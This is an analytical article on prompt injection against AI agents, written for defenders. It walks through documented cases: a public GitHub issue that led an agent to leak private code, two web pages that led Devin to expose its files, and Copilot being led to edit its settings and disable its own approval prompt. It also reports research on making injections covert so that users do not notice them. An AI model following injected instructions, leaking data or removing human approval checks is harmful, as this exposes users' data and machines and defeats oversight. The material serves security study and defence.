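
### GitHub MCP: private code in a public pull request

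The attack on GitHub's MCP server shows that an attacker may need little when the agent already has broad access. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* disclosed the attack on 26 May 2025. In the demonstration, a user with one public and one private repository had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through the server.

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and asked for information from all of the author's repositories to fix this.
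2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's issues and deal with them.
3. The agent read the issue and then, on the attacker's instruction, read the private repository.
4. The agent wrote what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and submitted it to the public repository. Anyone could read it there, including the attacker.

The delivery channel was a public issue, and the resulting actions were reading other data and publishing it. The pull request also served as the return channel. A single server combined all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

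heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server's code. The server works through the user's own account, so the agent could open whatever the user could open. Chang and colleagues label the attack tool-selection manipulation, because nobody had asked the agent to read the private repository. Each step was still an ordinary GitHub operation, and the malicious issue looked like a normal request for an improvement.

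The agent's users could have stopped the attack by checking each action before approving it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, the two researchers who found it, suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. The scan would catch an access key being added to a public pull request, but it would probably miss a paragraph about an unannounced product because that looks like any other text.

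### Devin: two pages that are harmful together

Devin works on its own computer in the cloud. To let users try the websites it builds, Devin has a tool that exposes a port on that computer to the internet and returns a public web address. (A port is a numbered entry point through which a program accepts network connections.) Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* identifies the tool from Devin's system prompt and notes that Devin could use it without human approval.

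The attacker splits the job between two web pages. Chang and colleagues describe what happens when Devin encounters them during web research or while investigating a GitHub issue:

- The page that Devin reads first tells it to start a web server that offers Devin's files, and then to visit another page.
- The other page tells Devin to open the server's port to the internet and leak the resulting address.

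Programmers often start web servers that only the same computer can reach, and these expose nothing to outsiders. Opening a port to show someone a website is the tool's intended use. But once Devin has followed the instructions on both pages, anyone with the address can browse its files. A filter that inspects one page at a time may approve both. To catch the attack, it would have to keep track of the file server Devin had started and take it into account when evaluating the request to open the port.

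The number of texts used in an injection is separate from the number of actions the agent takes. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a single page contains all the instructions. A filter could evaluate that page as a whole, although the agent performs the same steps. They classify the Devin attack as a multi-payload injection because its instructions came in complementary parts.

The port can stay open after the attack. Willison notes that an attacker can exploit it at leisure, so anyone investigating has to close the port as well as remove the pages. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes the same kind of attack on Manus, which, like Devin, has a tool that can expose ports. In that case, the exposed port led to the code editor on the agent's machine.

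### GitHub Copilot: turning off the approval prompt

GitHub Copilot normally asked programmers for permission before it ran a command in the VS Code editor. It could edit files in the open project without asking, and one of those files held the editor's settings for that project. An experimental setting turned off the requests for permission. CVE-2025-53773 resulted from this combination:

1. The attacker planted an instruction in source code, an issue or a web page.
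2. Copilot read it while helping the programmer, and added the setting to the file.
3. The editor applied the setting, and Copilot could now run commands without asking.
4. Copilot ran the attacker's command on the programmer's computer.

The programmer's approval was the main safeguard against step 4, and Copilot had enough access to remove it. McHugh's distinction explains only part of this. The attack began as capability abuse, because Copilot already had permission to edit the project file, but the edit gave Copilot a power it had lacked. The approval requirement was a dialog box in ordinary software, so the attacker did not have to persuade the model to abandon its safety training.

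McHugh's format stores an attacker's goals as an ordered list, so it can record both steps of this attack, changing a setting and then running a command. A record that listed only "ran code" would leave out the setting change that made the attack possible. The new setting also stays in the project after the conversation ends.

Amp, another coding agent, had the same weakness. According to Willison's summary, an injected instruction could make it edit VS Code's settings file to enable new commands and MCP servers, again allowing code execution. Amp's developers fixed the flaw, and Microsoft fixed Copilot's in August 2025. A developer who relies on approval prompts has to prevent the agent from editing the file that controls them, or require approval for any change to it.

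### Finishing the user's task as well

Chang and colleagues separate task-disrupting injections from task-preserving ones because disrupting the user's task may expose the attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to their supervisor. An injection that sends it only to the attacker is task-disrupting, and someone may notice that the supervisor never received it. An injection that sends it to both is task-preserving. The GitHub attack was task-preserving, but the two-page attack on Devin was not.

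An attacker may only need the agent to add one recipient to an email the user requested. The agent still calls the right tool once and completes the task, so it passes checks on its sequence of actions and on task completion. Only a check of the recipient list would catch the attack.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often users would see a sign of an attack in the agent's reply. They call a successful injection overt if the final reply reveals it and covert if it doesn't. The usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is then the sum of a covert rate and an overt rate:

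ASR = CSR + OSR

The researchers used the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 pairs that each match a user's task with an attacker's task. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each final reply disclosed the attack, and compared its judgments with another model's and with human labels.

Lee and colleagues began with 2,087 successful runs of earlier attacks. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent replied immediately after the attacker's task. In 68% of the covert ones, it went back to the user's task before replying. They attribute this to such agents' tendency to summarise whatever they did last. For example, an agent that has just changed a password mentions the change, but if it then adds up the user's spending for March before replying, it may report only the total.

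They used this pattern to build an attack that presents the injected task as a follow-up from the user and tells the agent to return to the original request afterwards. The table compares it with the earlier attack that had the most covert successes, a supposedly urgent message from the user. All figures are percentages of the 949 pairs, measured without defences.

| Model | Earlier attack: succeeded | Earlier attack: covert | New attack: succeeded | New attack: covert |
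|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 29.7 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0 | 11.8 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8 | 34.7 | 47.8 | 38.5 |

The new attack succeeded covertly more often than the earlier one on all four models, by 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points. On three of them, this was because it succeeded more often overall. The covert share of its successes was slightly lower than the earlier attack's on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and clearly lower on Qwen, at 65% against 79%. The share was higher only on LLaMA, at 73% against 54%.

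The researchers found better evidence that the instruction to return hides attacks when they added it to existing attacks. An attack that forges the markers between a conversation's turns succeeded on LLaMA in 32.1% of cases but was covert in only 2.6%. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 37.5% and 26.3%.

Defences affected success and disclosure differently. A system prompt that warned Qwen to ignore instructions in tool results left the new attack's success rate about the same, at 56.9%, but cut the covert rate from 36.0% to 21.0%, because the agent more often mentioned that it had followed the attacker's instructions. A defence that checks each tool call against the user's task cut the success rate to 11.2%, but the covert rate was 10.8%, so nearly all of the remaining successes were covert.

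These rates come from older models and are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The tests also assume that the user sees only the final reply, but many coding agents display each command as they run it. A covert attack is not necessarily task-preserving. For example, if an agent summarizing an invoice reports a false total without mentioning the injected instruction, the attack is hidden but the summary is wrong.

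### The promptware kill chain

Each case above combines several actions, and their order matters. Copilot could run the attacker's command only after the settings had changed, and Devin needed a server before it had anything to expose. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, describes such sequences as security analysts describe malware. It divides an attack into seven stages and applies them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

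| Stage | What happens | Cases, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected instruction enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | It gets past a refusal or another control | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | It has the model find out which data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | It survives beyond a single use | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders | 2 |
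| Lateral movement | It reaches other agents, applications or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | It achieves the attacker's goal | 36 |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Reconnaissance comes before the break-in in conventional attacks but after it in prompt injection, because attackers can use the injected text to ask the model what the application can do, even if they did not know which application would read the text.

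Command and control depends on both persistence and an application that fetches outside content. In a demonstration on ChatGPT in October 2024, a web page made the model save a memory with instructions to keep checking certain GitHub issues for commands. The attacker could then change the commands by editing an issue. In the other case, Reprompt, Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server during a session. Attackers who manage to run code usually install conventional malware and control the machine through that.

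The paper's main finding is that attacks have come to involve more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. The longest had five. The paper's table of results shows 22 cases with at least four stages, although the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15.

Some of that length comes from a broad definition of persistence. In nine of the 17 cases, the attacker's email or document stayed where it was until a search retrieved it, as in EchoLeak, and nothing was saved to the agent's state. Without those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17, but their share still rises, from none in 2023 to five of 12 in 2024 and 12 of 21 since. The paper also defines privilege escalation broadly. It equates this stage with jailbreaking but includes EchoLeak because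 Copilot automatically mixed the email with private data, while McHugh classes EchoLeak mainly as misuse of existing access.

The researchers also selected prominent cases, and many of the 36 are demonstrations, so they can't show how often criminals use longer attacks. They do show that such attacks have become possible as applications have gained memory, tools and connections.

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a shorter chain with three elements: prompt injection, a confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. This chain leaves out what happens after the break-in, but unlike the seven stages, it singles out the agent's ability to use a tool without asking, which the attacker had to create in the Copilot attack.

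### Meta's Rule of Two

If nobody can reliably stop a model from following injected instructions, a developer can still limit what the agent is able to do when it follows one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes such a limit, drawing on the lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs,
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data,
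- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or there has to be another reliable check. The trifecta covers only data theft, while the rule also covers payments, deleted files and altered settings because it includes "change state".

The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails (A), can open contracts (B) and can make payments (C). The company could remove A by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, although a criminal who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It could remove B by cutting off access to the contracts and the bank account, but then the assistant could do little of its job. The company would probably restrict C instead, by having an employee approve each payment. This would catch a diverted payment only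 if the approval screen showed the account number and the employee compared it with a record that didn't come from the invoice.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent could browse the web without access to private data, then gain that access after the developer has irreversibly cut off its communication.

The agents in the GitHub, Devin and Copilot attacks each had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervising them. Copilot's approval prompts provided that supervision until the injected instruction turned them off. Meta acknowledges that people may also confirm warnings without reading them, and treats the rule as a supplement to other safeguards.

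Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change state. An agent with that pair can do damage even if it has no private data to steal. Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

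Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes B much harder to judge. A developer can list the databases an agent can read, but deciding which systems matter requires predicting what an attacker could do with them. His wording also concerns only the user's security. Meta's example of an agent without B is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. An attacker might have it flood someone else's site with submissions, which would do little harm to the user but a lot to the site's owner.

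The rule also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss attacks that are saved in memory and take effect in a later session, such as Trojan Hippo. It would require approval in the later session only if the developer treated the saved memory as untrustworthy input.

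## How prompt injection differs from conventional software flaws

### A SQL injection and its repair

Suppose the accounts department also has an ordinary search page, with no language model, where employees look up invoices by supplier. The page's program inserts whatever the employee types into a command in SQL, the language of most business databases:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'`

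The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name starts and ends. If an employee types O'Neill, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database parses the rest as part of the command. The rest is not valid SQL, so the database reports an error. If an attacker puts valid SQL after the apostrophe, such as an extra condition that is true for every row, the database returns every supplier's invoices.

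A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately, with a placeholder in the command:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command without the name and then compares the name with the entries in the supplier column. O'Neill's invoices now appear, and the attacker's text matches no supplier. The programmer doesn't need to recognise attacks or predict their wording.

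### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025, David C warned security professionals not to expect a similar repair for prompt injection. His argument has three premises:

1. SQL injection and related flaws arise when a system executes data as instructions.
2. The right repair makes the system keep the two apart, whatever the data contains.
3. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

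He concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, so they should concentrate on limiting what a model can do after a successful injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built on databases without protection, and he fears the same pattern now that companies are adding language models to most of their applications.

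The first premise fits SQL injection. It also fits buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites part of a program's memory and the processor runs it. It doesn't fit every conventional flaw that resembles prompt injection. In a forged web request, for example, described below, no system mistakes data for an instruction.

The second premise is strongest for SQL, where an enforced separation can end the flaw. Even there, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, which the programmer has to check against a list. For buffer overflows, the nearest equivalent is a processor setting that marks regions of memory as not executable. This only hinders attackers, who got around it by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) estimate in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that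 a mature set of layered defences took about three decades to develop after buffer overflows were discovered.

The shared format of instructions and data does not fully explain prompt injection. A processor also handles everything as numbers, yet it can block some of them from being run, and an engineer could similarly label every token a model receives with its origin. The harder problem is that the data has to influence the model's output. A database can ignore the meaning of a supplier's name because it only compares the name with other strings. A model has to interpret an invoice to summarise it, and it uses the same computation to process prices and commands.

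Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a proof. In the models they consider, a word gets the same initial numerical representation whoever wrote it, and trusted and untrusted text then pass through the same layers. Suppose someone tries to tell from these representations whether a piece of text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap, and the error is zero only if they never overlap. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways and training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on other wordings.

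This supports the claim that training alone can't provide a guarantee. It doesn't establish that every such model can be successfully attacked, although the last step of the proof infers the second claim from the first. The property in the proof also differs from resistance to injection. It requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals and tool calls for any two texts with the same meaning, however they are encoded. A model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process the two kinds of text separately or have outside software authorise tool calls.

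### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They treat a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and define its separation score as

sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here s is the task, d is the data, and x is a probe, an unrelated extra instruction. D measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe moves from the data to the instructions, and E averages this over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero, because the probe's position would make no difference.

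Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers check the output for a word that indicates whether the model answered the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is the question "What is a group of crows called?" The word "murder" should appear only if the model answers the probe. The practical score is the percentage of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, among those it answers when they are in the instructions.

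The researchers tested nine models on SEP, a set of 9,160 such examples. These are the scores for five of them:

| Model | Basic prompt | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% |

After fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour, the seven open models answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. This side effect makes fine-tuning a weaker solution than it first appears.

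The low scores in the first column are partly due to the test's design. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. GPT-4 also helped generate the examples, which may have given it an advantage.

Larger models in the same family tended to score lower. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models ignore the probe because they struggle to do two tasks at once. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) also reports that robustness to distracting instructions declines as models get larger, and that many real failures come from harmless material such as to-do notes and formatting hints.

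*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself by giving each token two representations, one for instructions and one for data. The data representation starts as a rotated copy of the instruction representation. An attacker can't forge the difference by typing a special marker, because the application decides which representation to use. Pant and colleagues describe this as the kind of separation their result implies is needed. But both kinds of token still pass through shared layers, and the model has to learn what the difference means, so nothing forces it to act on that difference.

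### Training models to rank instructions

A model might not need a hard boundary if it learned that a developer's instruction outranks a sentence on a web page. Most large developers train their models to follow this ranking, with mixed results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

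The best recent evidence for training comes from Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*. Earlier methods give one rating to a whole response. This works badly when a model answers the user's question and then also obeys the injected instruction, because the response is partly right. SecOPD instead rates every token. The model responds to a text that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same text without the injection, scores the response. The rating of token zₜ is

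Aₜ = log P_copy(zₜ | clean text) − log P_model(zₜ | text with injection)

An answer to the user's question is likely with or without the injection in the input, and gets a rating near zero. Training discourages a sentence that obeys the injection, because the copy of the model that runs without the injection assigns that sentence a low probability.

Peng and colleagues applied this and two earlier methods to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They used the SEP examples but found SEP's word-matching test unreliable, so they had two language models confirm each apparent success. For the strongest attack, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended version and gave it ten tries per example.

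| Training | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker | Fixed attack on agents with tools | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign, which learns from pairs of good and bad responses | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO, which rates whole responses | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. Tests with fixed attacks can mislead. Meta-SecAlign, for example, stopped most fixed attacks but did little to stop an attacker that could adapt.

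SecOPD weakens David C's case for giving up on the model as a line of defence, since it cut the strongest attack's success rate by about nine-tenths with almost no loss of usefulness. It is still much less reliable than a parameterised query. A trained attacker succeeded on one example in eleven, and Peng and colleagues expect better attacks to succeed more often. They tested this attacker only on text answers, so its success against an agent with tools is unknown. The method also requires the application to identify the untrusted text beforehand, and it doesn't cover direct injection.

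*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why learned rankings are fragile. Applications tag each part of the context to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. They then tagged a whole conversation as the user's words. For passages in the style of the model's reasoning, the probes still assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning tag and only 2% to the user tag.

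Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out a secret, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, rewording the attacker's text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Style therefore seems to cause some of the failures, and an attacker can control a text's style but not its tags.

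### An objection to the goal of separation

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong aim. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email need not contain any command to the assistant. The assistant needs to know whether the statement is true, and if it ignored everything in outside emails, it would also ignore genuine approvals.

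One experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, while in the other it says only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. A version of the model with SecAlign training, which is intended to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%.

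The same training also helped less than expected on obvious attacks. Neither the original model nor the SecAlign version sent anything in response to injected emails from the LLMail-Inject contest. When told to report suspicious content, however, the original model flagged 89.8% of the emails and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. The SecAlign version had apparently learned to ignore such text, which doesn't help a user who wants a warning.

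Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. Their argument is informal and depends on the agent having no way to check the claims. If the company records approvals in its expense system, software can look up the refund there and ignore the claim in the email. But many everyday requests have no such record, so the argument still applies to them.

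### CaMeL: separation outside the model

David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, and cites a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major proposals. The design, CaMeL, accepts that a model may be fooled and restricts what a fooled model can affect. If an employee asked the invoice assistant to pay a printing firm's latest bill, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

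1. A model that sees only the employee's request writes a plan as a short program. It says to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and call the payment tool.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. To read the email it uses a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to each value that records where it came from and who may receive it.
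4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. The policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the approved supplier list.

In CaMeL, the model that writes the plan doesn't receive the contents of an invoice, so a line in the invoice can't add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the system. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the model send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop the message because it tracks where the data in it came from.

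CaMeL protects the agent's plan roughly as a parameterised query protects a SQL command. The attacker can supply a value but can't change the structure around it, and neither defence protects against bad values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about separation in general, since hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, if a company's policy accepts account numbers from invoices, CaMeL will allow a payment to an account number that an attacker put in an invoice.

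The second model can still be fooled. Damianakis and Psounis note that guarantees of this kind cover the order of actions and the movement of data but do not stop the model from being confused. An injected line in an invoice for $500 could make the second model return $50, whereas a database would return the stored value.

CaMeL also has practical limits. Its plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the language's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Some requests also can't be planned without reading the data. If the employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier has requested by email, the steps depend on what the email says, so an assistant that fixes its plan beforehand can't do the job.

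### Cross-site scripting, forged requests and confused deputies

Web developers know several other flaws in which one person's text or request takes effect with someone else's privileges.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into a website's page, and a visitor's browser runs it as though the site had written it. The code can then do what the visitor can do on that site. In the reflected form, the code is in a link, and the site copies it into the page that opens when the victim clicks. SearchLeak reached its victims the same way, through a link to Microsoft's search page that carried an instruction for Copilot. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the code in a comment or profile, and the site serves it to everyone who opens the page. An instruction planted in a shared document or an agent's memory works similarly.

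In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site where the victim is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the victim's login cookie, so the other site carries out the request. The site parses the request correctly, but nothing in the request shows that the victim meant to send it.

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler was allowed to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the billing records. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permissions to overwrite the records, which the user had no right to change. The CWE catalogue now lists this weakness as CWE-441.

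| Flaw | What goes wrong | Whose privileges the attacker gains | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database reads a value as part of a command | The application's | Parameterised query |
| Reflected or stored cross-site scripting | A browser reads text as page code | The visitor's, on that site | Convert special characters before displaying the text |
| Cross-site request forgery | A site accepts a request the user didn't intend | The logged-in user's | Require a secret value that only the site's own pages contain |
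| Confused deputy | A program uses its own permissions for someone else's request | The program's | Check the requester's permissions |
| Prompt injection | A model follows an outsider's text | The agent's, often including the user's accounts | Limit tools, data and routes out |

David C prefers the comparison with the confused deputy because it directs attention to privileges. He adds that a model is "inherently confusable", whereas Hardy's compiler could be repaired by having it open the debugging file with the user's permissions instead of its own. He reports a similar rule for models, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An invoice assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. This would prevent the unrequested payment, but it would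 also remove most of the assistant's usefulness.

The comparison fits altered answers less well. When the assistant reports a false total, it uses no permission that the attacker lacks, and the harm comes from the employee trusting the answer.

### Grammar, repeatability and signatures

SQL has a published grammar, so software can determine exactly whether an input would change the structure of a command. English has no such rule for telling a request from a report of a request. The same sentence can be content for one user and a legitimate command for another, as in the earlier example of the document with an address.

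This also limits signatures, which are patterns that a filter uses to recognise attacks. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction indefinitely. Signature filters have trouble with conventional attacks too, but there the developer can instead define what is permitted and reject everything else, for example by limiting a customer number to digits. A developer can't limit an email to an accounts department to a list of safe sentences in the same way.

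Conventional attacks are also easier to repeat. A database with the same contents gives the same result for the same query, so a tester can rerun an old attack once after a patch to see whether it still works. A model samples its output, so an injected instruction may succeed in only some runs. If it succeeds in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no success, so 20 failed attempts after a patch are weak evidence that the patch worked.

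A programmer can fix an instance of SQL injection for every possible input by replacing the concatenated string with a parameterised query. A vendor patching a prompt injection vulnerability usually closes a route or removes a permission, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, or retrains the model so that attacks succeed less often.

McHugh agrees that the comparison with SQL injection is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection, but defends it as a way to describe attacks. He notes that exploit developers break a buffer overflow into named parts, while people usually document a prompt injection by quoting the whole text. HOUYI, an earlier framework modeled on the structure of SQL injection, divides an attack into text that blends in, a separator that ends the current context, and the malicious instruction. In McHugh's own component model, the context-break is similar to this separator and serves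 the same purpose as the apostrophe in the SQL example.

This vocabulary is useful and doesn't conflict with David C's argument, which is about defence. But it can make analysts look for a breakout component in attacks that don't have one. The LLMail-Inject email that offered pizza in exchange for a confirmation made a request that the assistant treated as plausible, without needing to break out of anything.

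### Semantic Kernel: injected text that reached unsafe code

Some vulnerabilities combine prompt injection with a conventional flaw. Microsoft (2026) disclosed two in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search feature of the Python version. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with the city's name. The tool inserted the name into a line of Python code that compared it with each hotel's city, then ran the line. This is the same mistake as in the SQL example. An injected instruction could make the model supply a "city" that closed the quotation and continued with the attacker's code. In the demonstration, one prompt launched the calculator program on the computer that ran the agent.

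The developers had foreseen the danger, so the tool checked the line for a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions before running it. The researchers found useful names that weren't on the list and used other features of the language to reach the functions they needed. Microsoft's fix is mainly to permit a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons, and reject other constructs.

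The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code in a sandbox in the cloud, away from the computer that hosts the agent. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the host, and a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool that the model could call. The attack had three steps:

1. An injected instruction made the agent write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it could do no harm to the host.
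2. A second instruction made the agent copy the script to the host's startup folder.
3. The host ran the script the next time someone signed in.

The function wrote to any file path the model supplied, without treating any data as code. Microsoft removed the mark that let the model call the function and added a check that limits where developers' own programs can save files. A related upload function could do the opposite, copying private files, such as login keys, from the host into the sandbox.

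Microsoft's researchers attribute both flaws to the design of the tools, because the model was working normally when it turned language into tool calls. They advise developers to treat every detail a model can influence as though an attacker had written it. The official record of the first flaw, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies it as code injection (CWE-94) and doesn't list CWE-1427, the CWE entry for prompt injection.

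### SQL injection through a tool argument

In McHugh's test of a two-agent account-management system, the SQL injection was in the customer number that the second agent looked up. McHugh points out that a detector reading only chats and one reading only SQL would each miss half of the attack.

A parameterised query would have prevented the SQL injection, because the database would have treated the injected text as a customer number and found no match. But the attacker had also persuaded the second agent that the session was an approved diagnostic, so they might next have requested a record using another customer's real number, which is a valid value. To prevent that, the lookup tool has to check which customer is logged in and refuse to return anyone else's record. Both repairs are decades old, and they work even if the attacker deceives the two agents.

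### Which repair removes the flaw

These cases suggest a way to decide how much of a vulnerability is specific to AI. If a change to the surrounding software would prevent the harm even when the model follows any injected instruction, and would leave the application's legitimate uses intact, then the harm depends on a conventional flaw, and prompt injection was only the way to reach it.

| Case | Repair outside the model | What an injected instruction could still do |
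|---|---|---|
| Code in a hotel search | Permit only safe operations | Search for the wrong city |
| Script in the startup folder | Hide the copying tool and check file paths | Run code inside the sandbox |
| SQL in a customer number | Parameterised query and a check on who is asking | Look up the customer's own record |
| Private code in a public pull request | Limit each session to one repository | Publish misleading text in that repository |
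| False invoice total | Compare the total with the purchase order | Misreport anything for which there is no separate record |

The first three repairs block almost nothing users need, because no city's name contains a Python program and no customer needs to see a stranger's account. The repair for the GitHub attack blocks more useful work, since programmers sometimes want an agent to work across public and private repositories.

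The condition about legitimate uses is necessary because a developer can prevent any harm by removing enough tools. Without it, the test would classify an unrequested payment as a conventional flaw, because an assistant with no payment tool can't make one. The condition also makes the result depend on what the application is for. If a company's assistant only pays approved suppliers, ordinary software can enforce the supplier list without blocking legitimate payments. The same check would block legitimate payments at a company that often takes on new suppliers, because the account number on a genuine first invoice isn't on the list either.

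A single incident can contain both kinds of flaw. In SearchLeak, Microsoft could repair the late safety check and the forwarded image request without changing the model, and either repair would have stopped the theft of the email title by that route. Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in a link's text was a separate flaw. Even with both repairs, the same link could still have caused Copilot to give the victim a false answer.

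## Research taxonomies and what they reveal about defences

Many LLMail-Inject entries put forged system markers around their request, but the email that offered pizza did not. Both have the same channel and action, because in each case an email arrived and the assistant sent a message. Stripping forged markers would stop only the entries that use them, so a record of channel and action doesn't show which defence would have worked.

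Four taxonomies published between July 2025 and November 2026 record properties other than delivery channel and resulting action. They also differ in what they classify, which may be a whole threat, the parts of an attack, a passage of text, or an attack together with the task it interrupts.

### What each taxonomy classifies

McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, sort threats along three dimensions:

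- **Delivery vector** is direct or indirect. Indirect delivery covers web pages, documents (including emails), and databases or services that the application queries.
- **Attack modality** is the form or nature of the malicious content. It can be an image or sound, program code, or a hybrid with a conventional web attack such as cross-site scripting.
- **Propagation** covers instructions that alter the system's own instructions, and worms that copy themselves from one agent to another.

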